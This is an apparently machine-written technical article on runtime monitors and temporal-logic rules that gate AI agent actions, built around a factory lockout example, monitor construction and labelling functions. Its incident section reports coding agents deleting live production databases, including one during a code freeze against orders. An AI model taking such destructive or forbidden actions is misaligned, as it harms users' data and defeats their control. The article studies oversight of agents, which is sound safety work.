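# Runtime monitors for AI agent actions that are safe at one time and dangerous at another

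## Actions that are safe at one moment and dangerous at another

An AI agent is a program, usually driven by a language model, that chooses and carries out actions through software tools or a robot body. Agents edit files, run commands on servers and operate machinery, and the people who deploy them often want to check actions before they take effect. One way is to use a runtime monitor, a separate program that reads events as they are recorded and reports whether a rule is satisfied, violated or still undecided. Engineers used monitors on conventional software before trying them on agents, and they often write the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating when things are true.

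Rules about time matter most when nobody can tell from the command alone whether an action is safe. The same command is harmless in one world state and deadly in another. The world state is everything outside the agent that determines whether an action does harm, including anything nobody has measured.

Suppose a maintenance agent in a factory can issue the command "energise" after a repair, restoring power to a machine large enough for a person to climb into. The factory needs this command every day, and it is harmless when the machine is empty. The same command, with identical text, is deadly when a technician is inside.

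A list of forbidden commands cannot deal with this. If the factory forbids "energise", no machine can return to service after a repair, but if it allows the command, the agent can kill someone. Narrower rules, such as no energising at night or no energising of machine 7, only change which mistakes the factory makes, because safety depends on whether someone is inside, and the command does not include that information.

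Both kinds of mistake turn up in experiments. *RoboSafe* (2025) introduces a guard of the same name for robot agents and compares it with other guards on tasks in a simulated home. Without a guard, agents built on the language model GPT-4o carried out about 84% of the dangerous plans and completed 96% of the harmless tasks. AgentSpec, which uses fixed rules written by hand, lowered these figures to about 66% and 91%. ThinkSafe, which uses a model to judge each action, cut dangerous executions to under 8%, but agents then completed only 24% of the harmless tasks. RoboSafe, which checks each action against the scene around the robot, let through about 5% of the dangerous plans while agents completed 89% of the harmless tasks. These figures come from RoboSafe's developers, and better rules might have improved AgentSpec's results. Still, they show that a guard can stop most dangerous plans without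 blocking many harmless tasks, at least in a simulated kitchen where it can detect most of what matters.

### Four kinds of hazard

How hard a hazard is to catch depends on when it exists and who can see it. The easiest to catch are those visible at the moment of action, because checking the current state is enough to detect them. *RoboSafe* gives the example of switching on a microwave, which is safe with food inside and unsafe with a metal fork inside.

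Other hazards build up over time. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a household agent that puts water on the stove and then goes to fetch a package from the porch. The paper's rule is that the agent may not stay out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Turning on the stove and walking to the porch are each safe, but leaving the stove unattended for too long is dangerous. A monitor that sees only the present moment cannot detect this danger because it has no record of when the agent left.

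A transient hazard is brief and may begin after the last check. In the invented factory, a technician finishes the job, removes her lock and leaves, then notices a wrench on the floor of the machine and steps back in for fifteen seconds. The area was clear when someone reported it clear. If the agent energises the machine in those fifteen seconds, the cause of any injury is a race between the check and the action.

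A hidden hazard is one that the monitor's observations do not reveal at all. The factory example has a real counterpart. On 11 October 2012, Jose Melena, a 62-year-old worker at a Bumble Bee Foods plant in California, entered a 35-foot cylindrical oven as part of his job. According to the Los Angeles County District Attorney's *Bumble Bee Foods to Pay State's Largest Known Workplace Violations Settlement* (2015), his co-workers did not know he was there and loaded 12,000 pounds of canned tuna, which trapped him at the back. They then turned the oven on, and he died (UPI, 2015). Loading and starting the oven was their ordinary work. No AI was involved, but an agent with the same information would have had no better reason to stop.

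Changing the equipment can change the kind of hazard. The settlement required the company to install video cameras at its ovens, which can show a person inside, and to replace the old ovens with automated ones that workers never have to enter. Replacing the ovens removes the hazard, which no monitor can do.

### A language for rules about time

To write a rule that a machine can check, one needs a trace and a set of propositions. The trace is the sequence of events and facts up to the present. Propositions are statements that are true or false at each step of the trace, such as "the stove is on". For the factory, four propositions are enough: *energise* (the agent issues the command), *lock* (a technician attaches a lock to the power switch), *release* (a technician removes a lock) and *clear* (someone reports that the area is empty).

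Temporal logic adds operators that connect these propositions across time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999), the philosopher Arthur Prior introduced the modern form around 1960, largely to clarify old problems about free will and the open future. Computer scientists later used it to specify how programs should behave. Five operators cover most of what a monitor for agents needs. In the formulas below, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then".

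| Operator | Symbol | True now if | Factory example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | G φ | φ holds now and at every later step | G ¬energise: the agent never energises the machine |
| Eventually | F φ | φ holds now or at some later step | F energise: the agent energises the machine at some point |
| Until | φ U ψ | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that | ¬energise U clear: no energising before someone reports the area clear, and someone does report it |
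| Once | O φ | φ holds now or held at some earlier step | O clear: someone has reported the area clear |
| Since | φ S ψ | ψ holds now or held earlier, and φ has held at every step after that | ¬release S lock: a lock went on, and no one has removed a lock after that |

The first three operators refer to the future and the last two refer to the past. Only *until* and *since* are basic, and the others are defined from them. "Eventually φ" is shorthand for "true until φ", "always φ" means that ¬φ never holds, and "once φ" is shorthand for "true since φ". *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) applies the future operators to agents built on language models, using □ and ◇ for the table's G and F.

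Plain operators specify the order of events but not how much time passes between them, so each operator can also carry a time interval. O[0,30s] clear means that someone reported the area clear at most 30 seconds ago, and F[0,10min] φ means that φ will hold within ten minutes. In an example from *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017), a bank customer may withdraw at most $10,000 in any 30 days. Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30, and the second withdrawal breaks the rule although it is identical to the first. Charlie withdraws $2,000 on day 20 and $9,000 on day 60. His total is $11,000, but he stays within the rule because no 30-day window contains both withdrawals.

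### The rule for the machine

Factories already have a procedure, called lockout, for the danger in the example. Before working on a machine, each worker puts a padlock on its power switch. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets the requirements in *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*. Before restoring power, staff must check that everyone is safely positioned or out of the area. The worker who put on a lock must also be the one to remove it, with a narrow exception for workers who have left the site.

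A rule for the invented agent can follow the same two ideas:

G(energise → (¬(¬release S lock) ∧ O[0,30s] clear))

The formula means that whenever the agent issues "energise", no lock is still in place and someone has reported the area clear within the last 30 seconds. The middle part negates ¬release S lock, which is true while a lock is on, so the negation is true when no lock is on. The 30 seconds are a freshness bound, the maximum age at which a check still counts.

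Here is how the rule works out on one invented trace, with a single technician.

| Time | Event | Lock in place? | Age of last clear report | May the agent energise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Technician attaches lock | yes | none | no |
| 600 s | Technician reports area clear | yes | 0 s | no |
| 610 s | Technician removes lock | no | 10 s | yes |
| 625 s | (none) | no | 25 s | yes |
| 640 s | (none) | no | 40 s | no |

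The agent gets a window of about twenty seconds. If it misses the window, someone has to look again.

The formula has an easily missed flaw when two people work on the machine. Suppose Ana attaches her lock, Ben attaches his, and Ana then removes hers. A release has now followed the latest lock, so ¬release S lock is false, and the formula counts the machine as unlocked while Ben is still inside. OSHA prevents this by requiring each worker in a group to attach a personal lock and remove it only when they stop working. A monitor must likewise track locks by worker and check whether ¬release(w) S lock(w) holds for at least one worker w. This requires a richer logic, in which events carry data such as names. *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*, by Basin, Krstić and colleagues, surveys a family of tools built for it.

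If a monitor only logs violations, the machine starts anyway. A gate is a monitor that holds an action back until the check is complete. A monitor that is not a gate is like a tag on a machine's power switch. OSHA distinguishes these tags from locks, which physically keep the switch off, because a tag is only a warning and "may evoke a false sense of security".

### Safety and liveness

The rule for the machine is a safety rule, which means it forbids something. A liveness rule requires that something eventually happen. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines this difference precisely, and the difference determines what a monitor can detect.

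A property P is the set of infinite executions that comply with it. P is a safety property if every execution σ outside P has a point i after which every possible continuation leaves the execution outside P. In symbols, σ ∉ P implies ∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P, where σᵢ is the part of σ up to i and β is any continuation. A finite trace whose every continuation is outside P is called a bad prefix. If the agent energises the machine with a lock in place, the trace up to that step is a bad prefix, because nothing that happens later can undo the violation.

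P is a liveness property if every finite trace α has some continuation β such that αβ ∈ P. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a company that must eventually pay each valid invoice. A company that has not paid after three months may still pay in the fourth, so no finite record proves a breach, and a monitor may never reach a verdict.

Adding a deadline turns a requirement to do something eventually into a safety rule, because the rule then has an identifiable moment of failure. "Pay within 30 days", for example, is broken when the 30 days end without payment. For the same reason, the MonPoly tool of Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu accepts "eventually" only with a time limit.

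*Until* combines a safety requirement with a liveness requirement. ¬energise U clear forbids energising before the report and also requires that the report eventually arrive. If nobody ever reports the area clear, the rule is violated even if nobody is hurt. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be split into a safety part and a liveness part. For a gate, G(energise → O clear) is usually the better choice because it forbids energising before the report without requiring that the report ever arrive.

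An agent can satisfy a safety rule that only forbids an action, as the machine's rule does, by doing nothing. A gate that blocked every "energise" command, for example, would never break the machine's rule. The factory also needs each repaired machine to run again eventually, written G(repaired → F energise), and in practice it would set a deadline for this.

Even among safety rules, some suit a gate much better than others. Everything to the right of the arrow in the machine's rule concerns the present or the past, so a gate can allow or block the action at once. The stove rule concerns the future: G((on ∧ away) → F[0,10min] (¬on ∨ ¬away)), where ∨ means "or". Whenever the stove is on and the agent is away, one of the two must end within ten minutes. When the agent asks to leave the kitchen, the trace does not yet show whether that will happen, and it would be absurd to hold the agent at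 the door for ten minutes to find out.

### An ordinary command at the wrong time

On the evening of 26 February 2026, a routine clean-up command deleted the database of engineer Alexey Grigorev's online course platform (Grigorev, 2026, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*). Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file, and the command "terraform destroy" deletes the resources on that list.

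Grigorev had moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one. With an empty list, Terraform began to build everything again, and he stopped it partway. He asked the agent to delete only the new duplicates, and meanwhile copied over an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with an older one that listed the live platform. Grigorev did not notice. The agent then said it would run "terraform destroy" because this was cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one. That seemed logical to him, and he let it go ahead.

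The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with the network around it and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see from his own account, and restored it about 24 hours later. Nolan (2026) spoke to Grigorev for the Fortune article *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, and her account matches his.

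According to Grigorev, the same command would have removed only the duplicates if the agent had run it before unpacking the archive. A human read the command and approved it, so reading it more carefully would not have helped. A rule about order would have helped, such as G(destroy → (¬state_changed S plan_reviewed)), which lets the agent destroy resources only if someone has reviewed the deletion plan and the state file has not changed since. Nobody had reviewed such a plan that evening, and any earlier review would have lapsed when the file changed. Grigorev instead stopped letting his agents run Terraform commands at all. This is the forbidden list again, and it may well be the right choice for one person with one database.

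A better-known case fits less well, because the action would have done damage on any day. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the running system. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives, that Lemkin recovered the data, and that Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable. The freeze made the deletion a breach of orders, and a one-line temporal rule could express that.

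### Three questions to ask of a trace

Suppose the household agent from the stove example has been on the porch for four minutes. It has not yet broken the rule, and a monitor built from the formula would report the rule as undecided. A predictive monitor would use the trace so far, and what similar agents have done at this point in the past, to estimate the chance of a future violation. A shield uses a model of the world to check, before every action, whether the agent could still get the stove off or return in time, whatever else happens in the house. It permits only actions from which safety can still be maintained. At four minutes, a safe continuation probably still exists. But if the next errand is a drive across town and nobody can switch off the stove remotely, the shield has to refuse the errand before the agent leaves, six minutes before the formula's monitor would report a violation.

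## Building a monitor from a temporal-logic rule

Temporal logic defines whether a rule holds for an infinite execution, but a monitor only has the beginning of one. Anyone who turns a formula into a monitor has to decide what the monitor should report while the rest of the execution is unknown.

### Three verdicts

The usual solution comes from Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*. LTL is linear temporal logic, the logic of "always", "eventually" and "until", and TLTL is a version with real-time limits. For a finite trace u and a rule φ, their monitor reports:

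- true, if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ
- false, if no infinite continuation of u satisfies φ
- undecided, in every other case.

A trace with the verdict false is a bad prefix. A good prefix is a trace after which no later event can break the rule.

The third verdict matters for a rule such as ¬energise U clear, which forbids energising the factory machine in the example until someone reports the area clear. At the start, neither event has happened, so a monitor with only two verdicts would have to report the rule as broken, which is a false alarm, or as satisfied, which makes an unchecked machine look the same as a checked one.

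The verdicts true and false are final. Every continuation of a bad prefix is also bad, so after one violation of a rule that begins with "always", the verdict stays false and does not reveal later violations. Alamdari and colleagues therefore reset their monitor after each violation. A gate can avoid the problem by testing each command before adding it to the trace. If adding the command would make the trace a bad prefix, the gate refuses the command and leaves it out, so the trace stays free of violations.

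A monitor built this way doesn't need a model of the agent, because it checks only the execution it observes. Model checking, a related technique, examines every execution a system could produce, so it needs a precise description of the system. Monitoring is usually far easier to compute, and it works on black boxes, including language models whose internals most deploying companies can't inspect.

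### From a formula to a finite machine

Bauer and colleagues build the monitor in six steps.

1. Write down the rule φ and its negation ¬φ.
2. Turn each formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads infinite traces. It accepts a trace if it can follow the trace while passing through certain marked states infinitely often. One event may lead to several possible next states.
3. For each state of each automaton, check whether the automaton could accept any infinite trace from there. This is the emptiness check, and it takes time proportional to the size of the automaton.
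4. Let both automata read finite traces, and accept a trace if it can lead to a state that passed the check. The automaton for φ now accepts exactly the traces that could still end in compliance, and the automaton for ¬φ accepts exactly those that could still end in a violation.
5. Make both automata deterministic, so that each event leads to exactly one next state. The standard method uses sets of old states as the new states.
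6. Run the two machines side by side and merge states that behave alike. The verdict is false if the machine for φ rejects the trace, true if the machine for ¬φ rejects it, and undecided if both accept it.

The automaton for the rule ¬energise U clear has a waiting state and a finished state. It stays in the waiting state while the agent does not energise the machine, and moves to the finished state when someone reports the area clear. The automaton for the rule's negation stays in a waiting state while nobody reports the area clear, and moves to a broken state if the agent energises the machine during that time.

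If "energise" comes first, the automaton for the rule has no valid transition and rejects the trace, so the verdict is false. If "clear" comes first, the automaton for the negation rejects the trace instead, and the verdict is true. After any other event, both automata can continue, so the verdict is inconclusive. After the merging in step 6, the monitor has three states, one for each verdict. It is a Moore machine, which means that its output depends only on its current state. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, uses the same machines for observers who see only part of what happens.

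Every state in this example passes the emptiness check, but the check matters when instructions conflict. Suppose the agent must eventually energise the machine but must never do so after a fault: F energise ∧ G(fault → G ¬energise). If a fault occurs before the agent has energised the machine, no continuation can satisfy both requirements. The automaton may still have a state to move to, but it cannot accept any infinite trace from there. The monitor therefore reports false as soon as the fault occurs, without waiting for the agent to act. Bauer and colleagues prove that their monitor always gives its verdict at the earliest event that determines it.

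The final machine can be very large. Each state of the Büchi automaton records which parts of the formula are still outstanding, so a formula with n parts can produce up to about 2ⁿ states. Step 5 then forms sets of these states, and N states have 2^N sets. The final machine can therefore have around 2^(2ⁿ) states, which is more than four billion for n = 5. No construction can avoid this growth for every formula, because Kupferman and Vardi proved in 2001 that some formulas need a machine of doubly exponential size.

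Rules that people write in practice seem to produce much smaller monitors than the worst case. Bauer and colleagues released their construction as *LTL3 Tools* and ran it on 97 formulas from a public collection of specifications for real systems. Among the 54 formulas that can ever receive a verdict, the number of states in the monitor was in the same range as the length of the formula. The monitor was also smaller than the two Büchi automata in every case. If a formula would produce too large a monitor, the builder can skip step 5 and have the monitor keep a list of the states that the original automata could currently be in. This avoids the second exponential increase in size but requires more work at each event.

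### Rules that never get a verdict

For the other 43 formulas, the tool produced a machine with a single state that always outputs "undecided". The standard example is GFp, "infinitely often p". Suppose a rule requires a factory to keep inspecting its equipment forever. No finite trace can prove that the factory complied with the rule or violated it, because inspections may continue forever after the trace ends or may never happen again.

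Bauer and colleagues call a trace ugly if no continuation of it can produce a verdict, and a rule monitorable if it has no ugly traces. For GFp, even the empty trace is ugly. The table applies the same test to rules for the factory and the stove, where *off* means someone switches the stove off.

| Rule | Can a finite trace prove a violation? | Can a finite trace prove compliance? |
|---|---|---|
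| G ¬energise | yes | no |
| F off | no | yes |
| ¬energise U clear | yes, if the agent energises first | yes |
| F[0,10min] off | yes | yes |
| G F inspect | no | no |
| G(repaired → F energise) | no | no |

The last row is the factory's requirement that every repaired machine eventually run again. An idle machine, like an unpaid invoice, never proves a violation. A restarted machine doesn't prove compliance either, because it may break and never run again. Requirements of the form "whenever this happens, that must follow" are common in specifications and probably account for a good share of the 43 formulas.

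The rule "eventually switch off", or F off, is monitorable, but without a deadline it can never produce the verdict false, which an alarm or a gate needs. With F[0,10min] off, the monitor can sound an alarm or cut the power if the switch-off hasn't happened within ten minutes. Someone has to choose the deadline, and should leave a margin. If the pan catches fire after ten minutes, a deadline of eight leaves two minutes to act.

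Bauer and colleagues argue that safety rules are not the only rules worth monitoring, contrary to what many engineers believe. Their example, ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ Gp, is neither a safety rule nor the negation of one, yet every finite trace can be extended to one that yields a verdict. The example also shows why a gate should use only safety rules. An execution in which only p happens, forever, satisfies the formula, and one in which only q happens, forever, violates it, but the monitor reports "undecided" throughout both. The lack of an alarm therefore doesn't show that an execution complied with this formula, whereas it would for a safety rule.

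### Rewriting the rule after each event

Formula progression does without automata. After each event, the monitor rewrites the rule into whatever must still hold from the next step on. Writing prg(φ) for the result, the main cases are:

prg(G φ) = prg(φ) ∧ G φ

prg(F φ) = prg(φ) ∨ F φ

prg(φ U ψ) = prg(ψ) ∨ (prg(φ) ∧ (φ U ψ))

A plain proposition such as *energise* becomes "true" if it holds at the current step and "false" if it does not. If the whole formula simplifies to "true" or "false", that is the verdict. Otherwise, the monitor carries the new formula forward to the next step.

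When a technician finishes a repair, progression turns the rule G(repaired → F energise) into F energise ∧ G(repaired → F energise). The first half means the agent must eventually energise the machine. When it does, F energise becomes true and drops out, leaving the original rule. Progression, like an automaton, cannot give a verdict on this rule, but it does show what the agent still has to do at each moment.

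This is one reason Alamdari and colleagues chose progression for agents built on language models. Both people and language models can read the remaining formula, so the monitor can put it into the agent's prompt as a reminder. Because each rule stays separate, the monitor can also identify which one the agent broke, and operators can add or remove rules without rebuilding anything. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the method is sound, meaning that when it reports a violation, no continuation could have satisfied the rule. The proof assumes that the monitor always labels propositions correctly as true or false, which is a strong assumption when a language model does the labelling.

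A sound monitor can still report a violation late or never. For example, suppose an agent must eventually energise the machine, but never after a fault. If a fault occurs first, progression leaves F energise ∧ G ¬energise, along with the original ban. No execution can satisfy this formula, but it is not literally "false", so a program that checks only for "false" will keep reporting "undecided". If the agent then does nothing, the program never reports the violation. Testing after each event whether the remaining formula is still satisfiable fixes this, but it repeats much of the work that the automaton construction does in advance.

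The remaining formula can also grow. Thati and Roşu (2003), in *Monitoring Algorithms for Metric Temporal Logic Specifications*, keep it in a standard form that needs on the order of n·2ⁿ bits of memory for a formula of size n without time limits. An automaton with 2^(2ⁿ) states needs about 2ⁿ bits to record its current state, so in the worst case the two methods need similar amounts of memory while running. The automaton also needs space for its transition table.

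### Updating past-time rules

The rule for the factory machine avoids most of these costs because its conditions never refer to the future. Working at NASA's Ames Research Center, Havelund and Roşu, in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, showed how to check such rules with a few bits of memory. Their method relies on the fact that the value of a past operator depends only on the current step and on its own value one step earlier:

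O φ holds now if φ holds now, or if O φ held at the previous step.

φ S ψ holds now if ψ holds now, or if φ holds now and φ S ψ held at the previous step.

At each event, the monitor computes the current value of every part of the formula, from the smallest to the largest, and stores these values for the next event, so it never needs the trace itself. The basic version stores two bits for each part of the formula, while an optimised version carries over only one bit for each temporal operator. In Havelund and Roşu's example, this cuts 18 bits to three.

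The rule for the machine was G(energise → (¬(¬release S lock) ∧ O[0,30s] clear)). The recursion reduces ¬release S lock to a single bit that records whether a lock is still in place. The bit is 1 if someone attaches a lock now, or if it was 1 at the previous step and nobody removes a lock now.

The other condition, O[0,30s] clear, has a time limit, which Havelund and Roşu's method does not cover, but one stored timestamp is enough. Only the latest report matters, because if that one is too old, all the earlier ones are too. The whole monitor is three lines:

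```
locked     = lock or (locked and not release)
last_clear = time now, if clear; otherwise unchanged
allow      = not locked and (time now - last_clear) <= 30 seconds
```

Here it runs on an invented trace with one technician.

| Time | Event | Lock bit | Last clear report | Response to "energise" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | lock | 1 | none | |
| 100 s | clear | 1 | 100 s | |
| 110 s | energise | 1 | 100 s | refuse: a lock is in place |
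| 200 s | release | 0 | 100 s | |
| 205 s | energise | 0 | 100 s | refuse: the report is 105 s old |
| 210 s | clear | 0 | 210 s | |
| 215 s | energise | 0 | 210 s | allow: no lock, and the report is 5 s old |

The agent issues the same command three times. The monitor refuses it at 110 seconds because the lock is on, though the report is fresh, and at 205 seconds because the report is stale, though the lock is off. It allows the command at 215 seconds, but it would also do so if the report at 210 seconds were mistaken or if someone had stepped back into the machine at 212 seconds.

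The monitor has to start in the right state. Suppose its computer restarts at 50 seconds and sets the lock bit to 0. At 100 seconds a clear report arrives, and at 110 seconds the gate allows the agent to energise a locked machine, so only the padlock keeps the power off. Havelund and Roşu describe a variant of the operator, "weak since", that also holds if nobody has removed a lock since monitoring began. With this variant the bit starts at 1, and the gate treats the machine as locked until the monitor records a lock being removed. However, after a restart, a machine without a lock stays off until someone attaches one and removes it. Saving the bit to disk avoids this if nobody attaches or removes a lock while the computer is down.

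Rules written only about the past can, in principle, express any property that a gate could use. *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* (2012) proves that the safety properties are exactly those of the form "always P", where P concerns only the trace so far. P can be any condition on finite traces, including one that is very hard to compute, so the theorem does not guarantee a monitor that needs little compute. Still, the past form is often more natural. For example, "no energising without an earlier clear report" is G(energise → O clear). With future operators alone it becomes ¬(¬clear U (energise ∧ ¬clear)), which is harder to read.

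Even the stove rule can be stated in terms of the past: the stove has never been on for ten continuous minutes while the agent was away. A monitor can check this by storing one timestamp, the start of the current unattended period. It still can't report a violation until the ten minutes are up, so the rewritten rule needs fewer resources to monitor but gives no earlier warning.

### Counting steps and measuring seconds

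Plain temporal logic counts steps, and a step in an agent's log has no fixed length. Suppose the factory's rule required a clear report within the last three events instead of the last 30 seconds. In the trace above, the report at 100 seconds is three events old when the agent tries to energise the machine at 205 seconds. The lock is off by then, so the monitor would allow the command even though the check is nearly two minutes old. But if the log also recorded every door and conveyor belt, a report could expire within a second on a busy day.

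Metric temporal logic, the version with time intervals that Thati and Roşu use, attaches a timestamp to each event. Progression, which rewrites the formula as events arrive, can then subtract the time that has passed. With the stove on and the agent away, the monitor carries F[0,600s] (¬on ∨ ¬away), which requires the stove to be off or the agent to be back within 600 seconds. If nothing has changed after 240 seconds, this has become F[0,360s] (¬on ∨ ¬away), and if the interval runs out, the formula becomes "false". The monitor also needs a timer, because if it runs only when an event arrives, it cannot report a missed deadline until the next event.

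In *Monitoring of real-time properties*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2006) extended the three verdicts and the automaton construction to rules with real-time limits. Some of their automata use clocks that give the time until a future event. This time is not known in advance, so the monitor treats the value as an assumption and checks it as later events arrive.

In general, time limits can make a monitor need a lot of memory. Thati and Roşu bound the memory in terms of a number m, which is at most the size of the formula plus all the time constants in it. Their algorithm needs memory proportional to m if the rule uses only past operators. With future operators, the bound is of the order of m·2^m, but it does not depend on the length of the trace. They also prove that for some formulas, every monitor needs exponential memory.

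The stove rule has a limit of 600 seconds, which gives a bound of 2^600. That is too large to be a useful guarantee, but the rule can be monitored with a single timestamp. Rules with past operators can show the same gap. If a rule requires a safety inspection within the last 30 days and the clock counts seconds, its constant is 2,592,000, and the general algorithm could store a bit for each second. A program written for this rule stores only the time of the last inspection. It is therefore worth examining the particular rule before relying on the general bound. Where the general algorithm is the only option, a coarser clock makes the constant smaller. The stove's limit, for example, is 10 when measured in minutes instead of 600 in seconds.

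### What the monitor has to remember

The monitor needs only one timestamp because the factory's window reaches up to the present. If the rule instead required a report between 10 and 30 seconds old, to give people time to object, the latest report might be too recent while an earlier one qualified. The monitor would then have to store several timestamps. Rules that refer to particular people or amounts of money need even more memory.

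| Condition | What the monitor stores |
|---|---|
| A lock is in place | one bit |
| Someone reported the area clear at most 30 s ago | one timestamp |
| Someone reported the area clear between 10 and 30 s ago | the latest report at least 10 s old, and every newer one |
| Some technician's own lock is in place | one name for each lock now in place |
| The person removing a lock has at some time completed training | one name for each person ever trained |
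| A customer has withdrawn at most $10,000 in 30 days | every withdrawal in the last 30 days |

The fourth row fixes the case where Ana and Ben both lock the same machine. Havelund and Roşu left rules about data to future work, but their recursion applies to them directly. The monitor keeps one lock bit for each technician w. The bit is 1 if w attaches a lock now, or if the bit was 1 before and w does not remove the lock now. The gate blocks energising the machine while any bit is 1. When Ana removes her lock, her bit goes to 0 and Ben's stays at 1.

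A bit at 0 has the same effect as no bit, so the monitor can delete Ana's entry. The monitor's memory use then depends on how many locks are on at once, even if thousands of technicians pass through the factory over the years. A factory with 50 technicians and 200 machines has 10,000 possible pairs, but on a normal day the monitor would store only a handful.

The training rule is different because "once" has no time limit. If someone completed the course ten years ago, the monitor still needs a record of it today, so its list of names can only grow. Adding a time limit solves this. If training expires after two years, the monitor can delete names then, which probably also improves the rule. The bank's rule, from Basin and colleagues' example, has such a limit, but the monitor still needs the date and amount of each withdrawal to update the total as old ones drop out. Its memory use depends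 on how often customers withdraw money, so a burst of withdrawals increases both its memory use and its workload.

Keeping a separate bit for each technician also protects against events that arrive in the wrong order. Suppose Ana's lock is on, and she removes it at almost the same moment that Ben attaches his. The log might record either action first. If Ana's release comes last, a monitor with a single lock bit would count the machine as unlocked, while one with a bit for each technician would still record Ben's lock as attached.

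Leucker's (2025) *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* studies this problem in general, using a logic in which every rule gives the same verdict for all orders of independent actions. The resulting monitors can be enormous, because their size grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials as "until" operators are nested more deeply. For a single factory rule, it is easier to swap the independent events in a few test traces and check that the verdict stays the same.

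## Turning observations of the world into facts the monitor can check

The monitor for the factory machine in the example needs a true or false value for *clear* at each step. A real factory has cameras, floor sensors, work permits and technicians who say "I'm out" over the radio. A component called the labelling function turns the information from these sources into that value. If it wrongly labels the area clear, the monitor will apply the rule correctly and still let the agent energise the machine with someone inside.

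Alamdari and colleagues define a labelling function as a mapping L: (I × O)⁺ → 2^P. It takes the sequence of everything the agent has received and produced so far and returns the set of propositions that are true now. The input is the whole history because the latest event alone may not show whether a proposition is true. For example, a technician's message "same for machine 8" can't be understood without the message before it.

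Any proposition missing from the output counts as false, so the wording of a proposition determines what happens when an observation is missing. If the camera fails, a rule that blocks "energise" when *person_inside* is true will let the command through, because nothing has set that proposition to true, while a rule that requires *clear* will block it. The factory's rule contains one condition of each kind. Losing a clear report keeps the machine off, which is only an inconvenience, but losing a lock event makes the monitor treat a locked machine as unlocked.

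### Four ways to produce a fact

The table gives an invented factory example of each common kind of labelling function.

| Form | How it labels the area clear | A mistake it could make |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor threshold | A floor mat measures less than 5 kg | A technician is standing on the machine's frame, off the mat |
| Database query | The permit system lists no open work on the machine | Someone started work without opening a permit |
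| Classifier | A vision model labels the camera image "empty" | A panel hides most of the technician's body |
| Language model | The model reads "done in here" as a clear report | The technician had finished one task and was starting the next |

A threshold is easy to test, but someone still has to choose it. A pressure mat set to 5 kg registers a forgotten toolbox as a person, while one set to 60 kg misses a light technician. Classifiers and language models can handle messier input, but the cases in which they fail are much harder to list.

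Software agents are easier to label than factories because their tool calls are already structured. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) labels each call using pattern matches, permission checks and counters. The labels can record, for instance, that the agent has called the refund tool and that the amount is at most $42. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) computes propositions from tool names, arguments and returned values, and lets developers add their own true-or-false functions. TemporalGuard, a tool covered in the survey *SoK* (2026), turns conversation messages into propositions and checks past-time rules over them.

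A monitor whose labels come only from tool calls cannot check some rules. For one benchmark of customer-service agents, Xiao and colleagues wrote 37 rules that they could check from tool names, arguments and call order, and left out the rules that needed facts from the environment's database. Such a monitor can check that the agent looked up an order before refunding it, but not that the parcel arrived late.

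A deterministic labeller can also measure something narrower than its name suggests. Elkoussy and Perez wanted to know whether agents' answers about program code were based on what their tools had returned. Their deterministic label was true if every file name, identifier and number in the answer also appeared in some tool output. They checked this label against a language model's verdicts on whether the tool outputs supported every factual claim in the answer. The two criteria are different, because an answer can name only real files and still be wrong about what is in them.

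### A theorem that assumes perfect labels

Alamdari and colleagues call their progression-based monitor TRAC, for Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance. Its soundness theorem assumes a perfect labelling function, which assigns every relevant proposition and no incorrect ones. With such labels, TRAC is always correct when it reports "violated" or "satisfied".

The theorem gives no guarantee if the labeller sometimes makes mistakes. A labeller that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, has only a 37% chance of getting 100 steps in a row right (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Many of these errors would do no harm, because most rules depend on a few propositions at a few moments. But if the monitor has memory, the effect of a single mistake can last. If the labeller misses Ben attaching his lock, Ben's lock bit stays at 0 for as long as he works on the machine. By contrast, a missed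 clear report only adds the time it takes to look again.

Events can also change on their way to the monitor. In *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) model four kinds of distortion: an event can be repeated, lost, swapped with its neighbour or replaced by a different one. They mention that messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order. How much a distortion matters depends on the rule. A repeated lock event changes nothing in the factory's monitor, since the bit is already 1, but a repeated withdrawal would make a bank's monitor count the same money twice. Engineers who test a rule by swapping events in sample traces should therefore also try repeating and deleting some.

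### Judging a whole log or labelling its events

Language models can do two different jobs here. A model can read an agent's whole log and judge whether the agent broke a rule, or it can label individual events and leave the timing to a formula. Alamdari and colleagues compared the two in three simulated environments:

- In IPC-Trucks, a planning problem, agents deliver 20 packages by truck. One rule requires package 2 to arrive before package 1.
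- In TextWorld, a text game, agents cook a meal. They may take the knife only if they chop, slice or dice something within the next four steps.
- In ScienceWorld, agents carry out a task with a thermometer. They must measure a substance's temperature before putting it in a box.

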